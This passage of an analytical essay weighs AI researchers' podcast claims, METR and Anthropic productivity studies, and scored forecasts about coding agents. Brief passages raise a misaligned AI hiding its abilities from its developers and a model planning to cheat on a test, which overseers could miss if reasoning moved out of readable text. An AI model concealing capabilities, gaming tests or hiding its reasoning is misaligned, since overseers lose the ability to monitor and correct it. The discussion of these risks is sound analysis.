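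### Patel's doubts and his change of mind

Patel used what he learned from the labs to make his own forecasts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the labs' behaviour didn't fit the idea that human-level AI was only a few years away. The labs were paying a whole industry to build reinforcement learning environments that taught models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this training made sense only if models would not soon learn on the job as people do, in which case artificial general intelligence was not close.

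Patel had raised the same worry in May, when he asked Douglas and Bricken whether labs would have to build an environment for every skill, which might mean "a decade of grinding through these sub-skills". Douglas called it a question of efficiency, but wouldn't say how labs were weighing people's time against compute. Patel also suggested that models were missing something because they didn't learn from failure the way people do. Bricken replied that people often need feedback too, like a student who is lost in a proof until a teaching assistant points out the mistake.

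Neither answer seems to have convinced Patel, but his essay doesn't mention the exchange. For his main argument, he mostly cites other writers, such as the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the environments to the 1980s practice of paying experts to help program their knowledge into computers. He also cites Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning yields poor returns, and borrows short phrases from Satya Nadella and Andrej Karpathy, both former guests. In an interview released a week earlier, Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that models generalise much worse than people. This is close to Patel's central complaint, but he doesn't credit Sutskever.

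Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training process for each laboratory's slides and every other small task.

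Some people had told Patel that labs only needed to automate AI research, after which millions of automated researchers would work out how to learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also pointed out that a lab doesn't need to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research. He expected AI to match human learning on the job in another 5 to 10 years.

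The argument based on the labs' spending is weaker than it sounds, because labs need income while they do research. A company that expected to automate all office work within three years could still profit today from selling a model that was good at Excel. Patel conceded that it makes sense to build widely used skills into a model once, so that it doesn't have to relearn them for every customer.

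Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. AI's ability to solve famous problems that defeated mathematicians for decades makes it harder to maintain his earlier argument that a system must learn like a child before it can do original research.

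### Readers of the transcripts

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, someone asked how frontier labs test a major change to a model before spending a huge amount of compute on it. One reply was based on Patel's 2024 interview with Douglas. The commenter wasn't an AI researcher and had no access to a lab, and posted the reply as a comment rather than an answer because they didn't think it was good enough.

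Douglas said that researchers identify a few large problems with a model and work backwards from them. The commenter inferred that labs give teams something like missions, and that the teams then propose small tests of possible solutions. The commenter also guessed from Douglas's remarks about dividing up compute that departments have budgets, that a researcher can try a small idea without much permission, and that larger experiments need a formal case. The commenter labelled these as guesses. They are plausible, but Douglas didn't describe any such approval process.

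The commenter also made some errors. To describe Douglas's work, the commenter quoted his personal website, which described research on robot manipulation, although Douglas had told Patel that he mostly worked on inference. The commenter wondered whether slow approvals could explain the "0.5 elasticity" that Douglas had talked about, but that number came from an arithmetic mistake by Patel. Inference Magazine avoided the mistake by quoting Douglas's original guess.

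The person who asked the question eventually said the labs' process sounded less systematic than they had imagined. But they were replying to someone who stressed intuition, small tests and persuading managers, and who did not cite the interview. The thread shows that a reader used the transcript to form an impression of the labs, but not that the transcript changed anyone's mind.

People also used Amodei's earlier interview with Patel in very different ways. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, recalled that Amodei had predicted something much like artificial general intelligence within two to three years. The commenter cited this 20 months later while arguing that company leaders have strong incentives and that their forecasts should count for little. Aschenbrenner had used what was apparently the same interview for reassurance about data. The two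 uses are compatible, since Amodei could know a lot about his company's work on data and still be bad at predicting dates.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a detailed commentary, engages more directly with a safety question. Amodei told Patel that if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed, everyone would know. The commentary responds that a sufficiently capable and misaligned AI might hide its abilities, or that a lab might keep such a system to itself. Because the commentator is arguing with Amodei's claim, it matters little whether Amodei had inside knowledge.

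### Will models keep reasoning in readable text?

The May 2025 interview with Douglas and Bricken also has a segment of less than four minutes called "Neuralese", which means reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words. Safety researchers care about this because people reading a written chain of thought may notice, for example, that a model is planning to cheat on a test, and they would lose that warning if models stopped reasoning in words.

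If someone later warned that labs would give up readable reasoning to save compute, it would be hard to trace the warning to the podcast without a citation, because the idea was already circulating. It could also have come from technical research or from Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, where he wrote that models might reach human-level intelligence by thinking out loud, but that reasoning through internal states would surely be much more efficient.

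## Can researchers judge how much AI speeds up their own work?

Forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research requires knowing how much it already does, and the obvious people to ask are the researchers who use it. In March 2024, Trenton Bricken told Patel that Claude could write only small modules of code for him. He expected it to speed up a lot of his engineering soon, and thought it might automate most of his tasks within a few years. When Patel asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Bricken said, "No, in a way that accelerates research," and added that the gains compound because faster engineering lets him run more experiments.

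Others drew a closer link between coding and research. In August or September 2025, a scientist at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Another expected tools that would "add 5x" to their coding speed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly estimated in August 2026 that its research had sped up greatly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

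These remarks are about different quantities. AI can save time on a task, help people produce more code, or speed up the improvement of AI itself, and a large gain in one can come with a small gain in another.

### How a tenfold gain in coding shrinks

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to test and working out why it failed. If coding becomes k times faster, the researcher finishes projects faster by a factor of

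1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

Progress also depends on compute. Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini implies an exponent of about 0.30 for research labour, assuming a fixed supply of chips, constant returns and the Cobb–Douglas formula. The last column of the table uses that exponent.

| Coding speed | Speed of the researcher's projects | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.09 times |
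| 5 times | 1.7 times | 1.17 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.20 times |
| Instant | 2 times | 1.23 times |

So coding ten times faster would make AI progress only 20% faster. The figures are illustrative, and they become too low once AI helps with the non-coding half of the week. If AI also made half of that work ten times faster, the researcher in the example would finish projects 3.1 times as fast, and progress would be 1.4 times as fast. AI may already be helping with non-coding work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

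People also change what they do when some tasks start to take less time, so the question "how much faster are you?" is ambiguous. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer splits an eight-hour day between writing documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests (proposed changes to code), which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour.

| Work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed-up |
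|---|---|---|---|
| The old day's work: 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| The new day's work: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 times |

An engineer who judges AI's speedup by today's work will honestly answer "three times", but without AI they would never have spent 20 hours on those pull requests. In METR's example, where value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests (√(documents × pull requests)), AI makes the day's work 2.2 times as valuable. The gap between speedup and added value is wider for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick.

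### What happened when METR timed developers

METR also tested whether people can tell how much time AI saves them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

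Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and the study relied on their own records of hours worked. They misjudged only how much difference AI made. That is harder to judge, because someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

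Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said AI made the work easier. They may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

The study is a limited guide to frontier labs. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, their maintainers knew them extremely well, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The type of code also matters within a lab. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, suggested that the code a lab uses to serve its models may resemble these mature projects more than throwaway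 experiment scripts do.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR started a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero effect.

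METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users were less likely to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

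The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed in 2026. But developers may still misjudge that effect, because better tools can turn a slowdown into a speed-up without making people any better at estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it, compared with 28% and 20% a year earlier. About half responded to posts in internal Slack channels and half to direct messages sent to people on 20 teams. The first item in the *Claude at Work Survey* was the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledged that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of its product.

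As partial support, Anthropic pointed out that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests a day when it adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. But pull requests can get smaller. Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of all their work, wouldn't have happened otherwise. If none of that extra work had any value, the 50% gain would shrink to roughly 26%. The true gain is probably in between, because the extra work included useful work such as documentation and testing as well as nice-to-have dashboards. The pre-training team used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that was running extra experiments, as Bricken had predicted.

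Anthropic also argued that its staff may do better than METR's developers because they have learned which tasks to delegate. That may be part of the explanation, but METR's developers could choose to work without AI when they thought it wouldn't help, and they were still slower.

Anthropic used a later staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

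Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses work records instead of employees' estimates to measure how much of the company's work is automated. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

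This avoids some of the problems with asking employees, but Anthropic's own model did the rating. The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because a category counts only once it moves from "collaboration" to "led". The 26% is a share of work, not a speed-up. If those tasks had taken up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, people would work 1.35 times as fast, but in practice they still have to supervise.

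### Code is the easiest thing to count

The largest numbers are about code. Anthropic said an eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the real gain, according to the news site tokenfeed. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated a fourfold boost, which the company also thought was somewhat too high. Claude's share of the company's code was 80% in The Next Web's headline and 90% in tokenfeed's.

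These percentages show only who writes the code, and an engineer who directs and reviews everything Claude writes could still work at the old pace. The eightfold figure measures volume, but faster coding can't multiply useful output that much if other work holds it back. Thomas Kwa of METR made this point about Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. If half of a project is non-coding work and that half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the amount of code people produce. An eightfold increase therefore means that most of the new code needed much less planning and checking per line than the old code, or that AI was also doing much of that work.

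Code volume is just as misleading outside the labs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, even though AI slowed them down. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, also cite earlier field studies in which AI raised counts of code, commits or pull requests by 14% to 51%. They warn that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code that does the same job, or developers may split one change into several.

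### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate the pace of AI progress itself. METR examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

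The estimate of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an overall interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 (RSI is recursive self-improvement). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

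Even so, the result is a useful check on the staff's estimates. If labour's exponent is 0.5, a fourfold gain in what researchers get done would double the pace of progress, so the employees' estimate of 4 and METR's of 2 could both be roughly right. With an exponent of 0.30, the same gain would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The employees' figure is an estimate of how much more researchers get done, so forecasters can't use it directly as the speedup in AI progress.

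Brinsa reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at just below two in the private version of its August risk report. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

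### Which self-reports deserve weight?

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the figures don't represent technical workers in general, but the same respondents gave both sets of answers.

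METR also examined the seven people who put the gain in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust the feeling of speed, or they may have overcorrected. Either way, speakers who have seen their own estimates fail a test deserve more attention.

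A change over time could be more informative than a single figure, because someone who always overestimates by the same proportion can still notice a real increase. But METR's respondents estimated their gains for March 2025 (1.3 times) and March 2026 (2 times) at the same time, and Anthropic's staff also had to recall the previous year. It would be better to ask the same people the same question each year, as METR hopes to do. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much value staff produce, since they may be better able to judge it than the staff themselves.

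The most reliable remarks in an interview are about things the speaker has directly observed. Bricken knew that Claude could write only small modules for him in 2024. More than half of Anthropic's surveyed staff said in 2025 that they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Respondents may have understood "fully" differently, but they didn't have to imagine a working day without AI. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's view that its employees' fourfold estimate was too high, also deserve weight.

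A researcher's claim to be several times faster with AI deserves much less weight, and it is weak evidence of the pace of AI progress unless the researcher explains how the time saved leads to better models. Interviewers would learn more by asking which tasks the guest has stopped doing, how often they redo the AI's work, and which experiments they ran last month that they couldn't have run a year earlier.

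## Which claims and predictions held up?

Outsiders can check a forecast once its date has passed, unlike most claims about how much faster AI makes a researcher. When Douglas and Bricken returned to the podcast in May 2025, Patel said he wished they had recorded predictions the year before, and Bricken replied, "Hold us accountable."

### A scoring rule

Scoring forecasts fairly requires fixing the rules before looking at the results. Here, a forecast gets a score only if it has clear wording, a date, a deadline and a test. If the speaker gave a range of dates, the last date is the deadline. If the speaker offered an easier and a harder version, the harder one counts. The test should not depend on the answer, so it should come from someone with no stake in the forecast and ideally predate the forecast.

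For coding, METR's time horizon fits this description, because METR introduced it in March 2025, two months before Douglas's main forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on the same tasks. One way to write the curve is

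P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Test | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman, May 2024 | Models "carry out a whole coding project" | May 2026 | Large projects from one set of instructions | Held |
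| Schulman, May 2024 | AI replaces his own job in "maybe five years" | About May 2029 | An AI does the job | Not yet due |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Agents do nearly a junior engineer's day of work | May 2026 | 50% time horizon of 8 hours | Held |
| Douglas, May 2025 | An agent applies three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | Repeated trials on new photos | Unresolved |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Computer use is "well on track to be solved" | None | None | Too vague |
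| Schrittwieser, autumn 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | 50% time horizon of 8 hours | Held |
| Schrittwieser, autumn 2025 | A model matches experts in many industries | End of 2026 | Judges compare its work with experts' | Not yet due |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents need about a decade to work like an employee or intern | About 2035 | Employers use them that way | Not yet due |
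| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of an AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI set no public test | Too vague |

Of the nine claims and predictions, three held up and none failed. The other six can't be judged because they are not yet due, are too vague, or lack a decisive test. All three that held up are about coding, and two rely on the same measurement.

### A day of a junior engineer's work

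Douglas expected that, between the end of 2025 and May 2026, agents would do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer". He then added an easier version, "a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". By METR's measure, the easier version came true within three months. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the 50% horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

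The harder version came true in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026).

The success rate matters because an engineer who completed only half of their assignments would not keep the job for long. METR first estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 14.5 hours with 50% success, but tasks of about an hour with 80% success. It later corrected these figures. By those first estimates, someone who needed an 80% success rate could not yet have given the model a day-long task.

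The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If they are too high by that much, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 5 hours instead of 12. But the rate of growth hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Even from 5 hours, if horizons kept doubling every four months, models would have reached eight hours around May 2026, just in time for Douglas's prediction to hold.

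METR warns that eight hours on its tasks is not eight hours of a professional's normal work. The people it pays average about five years of experience, but they start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast thinks someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). That weakens many claims based on the chart, but this one less so, because a junior engineer is often new to the code too.

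The quality of agents' work is a stronger reason to doubt the description "quite competent". METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. On one popular coding test, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic checks.

### Schulman's coding projects

In May 2024, when models helped with code mostly by suggesting single functions, Schulman told Patel that "even in one or two years" models could take high-level instructions, write the files, test them and revise the result. He introduced this with "you could imagine", but the timeframe and description are specific enough to check.

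Wiblin writes that by December 2025, social media was full of games and apps that Claude had built from a single short prompt in 10 or 20 hours of independent work. Epoch AI ran a more careful test. According to One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and used $251 worth of tokens to build a software package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 was public by early May 2026, so the ability existed before Schulman's deadline.

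Schulman also expected that being able to complete longer projects would not be enough for AI to match a human colleague. He thought models might still lack "taste or dealing with ambiguity". He gave no date, so the remark has no score, but later evidence supports it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's tests of longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff found none of the designs useful.

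### Is computer use solved?

Computer use means operating ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In May 2025 Douglas admitted that agents were worse at it than he had expected a year earlier, but called this "a sort of temporary lapse". He argued that it doesn't differ fundamentally from coding, because a model can take in a picture of a screen as tokens, and the main difficulty is that tasks with automatic feedback are slightly harder to set up. He also said labs had put more people on coding because it was more valuable.

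Patel asked Douglas whether, by May 2026, he could tell an agent to open Photoshop and add three effects in a row, including some that required selecting part of a photo. Douglas said "Totally," and gave the same answer about booking flights.

A fair test of either forecast would count successes over many unfamiliar photos or bookings, since one successful demonstration is not enough to judge by. Bricken said that even an early internal version had planned a camping trip for him through a government booking site, and that agents mainly lacked reliability on websites with cookie banners and other obstacles.

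Douglas was more careful about taxes. He thought that by May 2026 an agent could click through tax software and search someone's email for receipts, but not do the taxes "with a high degree of trust". When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas said agents would "absolutely" be able to handle receipts for company expense reports. He still said that doing taxes depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train for it.

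Patel objected that this was "not a real prediction", and he was right, because if agents can't do taxes, Douglas can say that nobody cared about that task. But the condition suggests that Douglas didn't expect coding skill to spread to every office task without specific training.

### Schrittwieser against Karpathy

In autumn 2025, two well-known researchers seemed to disagree completely about agents. One was Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he extended the recent trend to predict that agents would work full eight-hour days by mid-2026 and that a model would match experts across several industries before the end of that year.

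The notes for his October podcast appearance, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, give the forecast as agents working a full day "by 2026". Read literally, that means by the start of the year, in which case the forecast came true several weeks late. The table uses PPC Land's version because it is more precise.

That same month, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that people should talk about the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He said agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers properly and did not remember what people taught them. "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues," he said. He based this estimate on 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and admitted that "it just feels like a decade to me."

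Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal. Karpathy had clearly underestimated how soon agents would change programming, but in October he had also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. His forecast was about something broader, an agent that an employer could hire in place of an employee or intern.

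By that standard, his forecast could still prove right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

The same result counts against Schrittwieser's forecast about experts, though on 5 December its deadline was still 26 days away. GDPval is a better test of that forecast. Professional judges compare AI work with that of human experts in many fields, and scores have been rising very quickly, according to One Useful Thing. He could therefore be right by GDPval while the same models still fall short as employees, because an employee also has to work out what the task is and keep track of what happened last week.

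Schrittwieser's and Karpathy's forecasts conflicted less than they seemed to, because Schrittwieser was extrapolating performance on well-defined tasks, while Karpathy was guessing when agents would be able to handle an ordinary job.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's target of an AI research intern by September 2026 was a goal rather than a forecast, and a company may set a goal it expects to miss. OpenAI also didn't say publicly which tasks such an intern should do, how much supervision it could have or how often it should succeed.

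Under a lenient definition, AI had probably reached that level. Some human interns spend much of their time running experiments that others specify, and Anthropic estimated that in August Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under a stricter definition, in which the intern also proposes worthwhile projects, METR's failed evaluation designs suggest it had not, though METR tested only public models.

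METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its conclusions on 23 September. It found the model much better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. This can't show whether OpenAI met its goal, because fully automating AI research is far harder than doing an intern's work, and Mythos 5.2 is a different company's model.

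### Did "nines of reliability" hold agents back?

Explanations need a different check from forecasts, because someone can predict an event correctly for the wrong reason. In March 2024 Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models couldn't stay with a task for hours or weeks. Douglas instead blamed a lack of "nines of reliability", meaning that a model won't be much use as an agent if it can't complete successive steps with a high enough probability.

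If every step has to succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps is

p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Douglas said that at 99% reliability per step, chaining "doesn't become a problem". That is roughly true of ten steps but not of a hundred. The idea is attractive because each extra nine of reliability makes the feasible task about ten times longer, as the last column shows. The theory also explains why agents could seem to arrive suddenly. Douglas expected something like a step function, and Wiblin describes the change in December 2025 in similar terms. As errors became rarer, delegating a well-specified task became quicker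 than doing it oneself.

In May 2025 Douglas withdrew the explanation, saying it was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He now thought agents lacked context and struggled with changes across many files, or with vague tasks that required much exploration, but did well wherever they had a good feedback loop. Bricken disagreed and said, "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He thought people underestimated models because they gave them poor prompts and tools.

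METR's data can help decide between them. METR usually runs each task six times. If agents failed only through random slips, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% to 7% of tasks near a model's 50% horizon. But on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

The theory also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. That would be 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25 minutes. Evidently, some tasks are beyond a model however carefully it works, while others that take people just as long are easy for it.

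Douglas was right to change his mind, although Bricken's view explains some of the results. On the remaining third of tasks, GPT-5 succeeded only some of the time, so making fewer mistakes would help there. The two explanations also overlap, because an agent that lacks context will make more mistakes at each step.

The formula also leaves out recovery from errors. Schulman predicted in 2024 that better models would get better at this. If a model gets 90% of steps right and then notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 1% of steps fail. Its chance of completing ten steps is then 90%, compared with 35% without recovery.

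Schulman's guess about how the ability would grow seems to have held up less well. Patel asked whether each step up in task length, from an hour of human work to a week and then a month, would need ten times the compute. Schulman doubted there would be a clean scaling law unless someone set up the experiment very carefully. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a fairly clean one in two families of open models. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

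In 2024, Douglas complained that nobody had properly studied success on long tasks, and proposed sorting tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days to see how models did at each length. A year later, METR published its time horizon metric, which does almost exactly that.

### The drug that wasn't new

In the May 2025 interview, Bricken said his friend Sam Rodriques and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse had "discovered a new drug" and were patenting it. He used the story to answer people who thought models couldn't be creative or do new science.

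FutureHouse's own announcement that month was more modest. Its AI system, Robin, had identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already approved in Japan, as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Humans carried out the laboratory experiments. These tested the drug only on cells, so nobody yet knew whether it would work in patients.

Patel immediately asked whether the AI had designed the molecule in one attempt, so the phrase "new drug" misled at least one well-informed listener. Bricken then said that he had only heard about the work in conversation and that they should check the full announcement. He correctly said that the model had read the literature and proposed experiments for people to do. Anyone who quoted only his first sentence would have repeated the error.

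The example still gives his argument some support, because finding a promising new use for an old drug is a scientific contribution. But it is weaker evidence of creativity than inventing a new drug would be.

### Did outside forecasters do better?

The fairest test of Douglas's forecast is to compare it with what METR's trends predicted from the information available when he made it, in May 2025. At that time, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months pointed to September 2026. A faster trend of one every four months, which fitted recent models better, pointed to the end of January 2026. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so Douglas's range was better than the long-run trend but no better than the recent one.

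Some outsiders expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter pointed out that the best score that month was 75%. Another noted that the scenario's faster curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, meaning that a model could complete tasks that take a person four hours with 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 was at about an hour the following February.

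Others underestimated AI progress. Wiblin calls his video on why experts' timelines had lengthened possibly the worst-timed thing he ever published, because coding agents took off as he was finishing it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is a similar admission by a METR researcher. After the results of February 2026, the researcher no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The researcher now guessed that they would succeed half the time on tasks of more than 100 hours, if that could still be measured. METR's existing tasks became unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

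Patel's guests weren't all optimistic either. Wiblin recalls that Patel's interviews dominated the industry's discussion in autumn 2025 and were mostly about why AI couldn't do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance. Agents then improved greatly, although Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles.

Several outside forecasts can't be scored yet. Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizons grow in proportion to compute:

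future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The model predicts that if OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028, as the company's projections implied, AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. It assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips, so it would no longer apply if there were a software intelligence explosion. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, but in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of labs' compute. In July 2026, Wiblin still put the doubling time at four months.

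On this evidence, researchers at the labs were somewhat better than outsiders at predicting the next year's progress in coding agents. They knew what their employers were training models to do. But Douglas and Schrittwieser both worked at Anthropic, and their forecasts came true with the same model, so the two forecasts count as little more than one success.

### The remarks people remember

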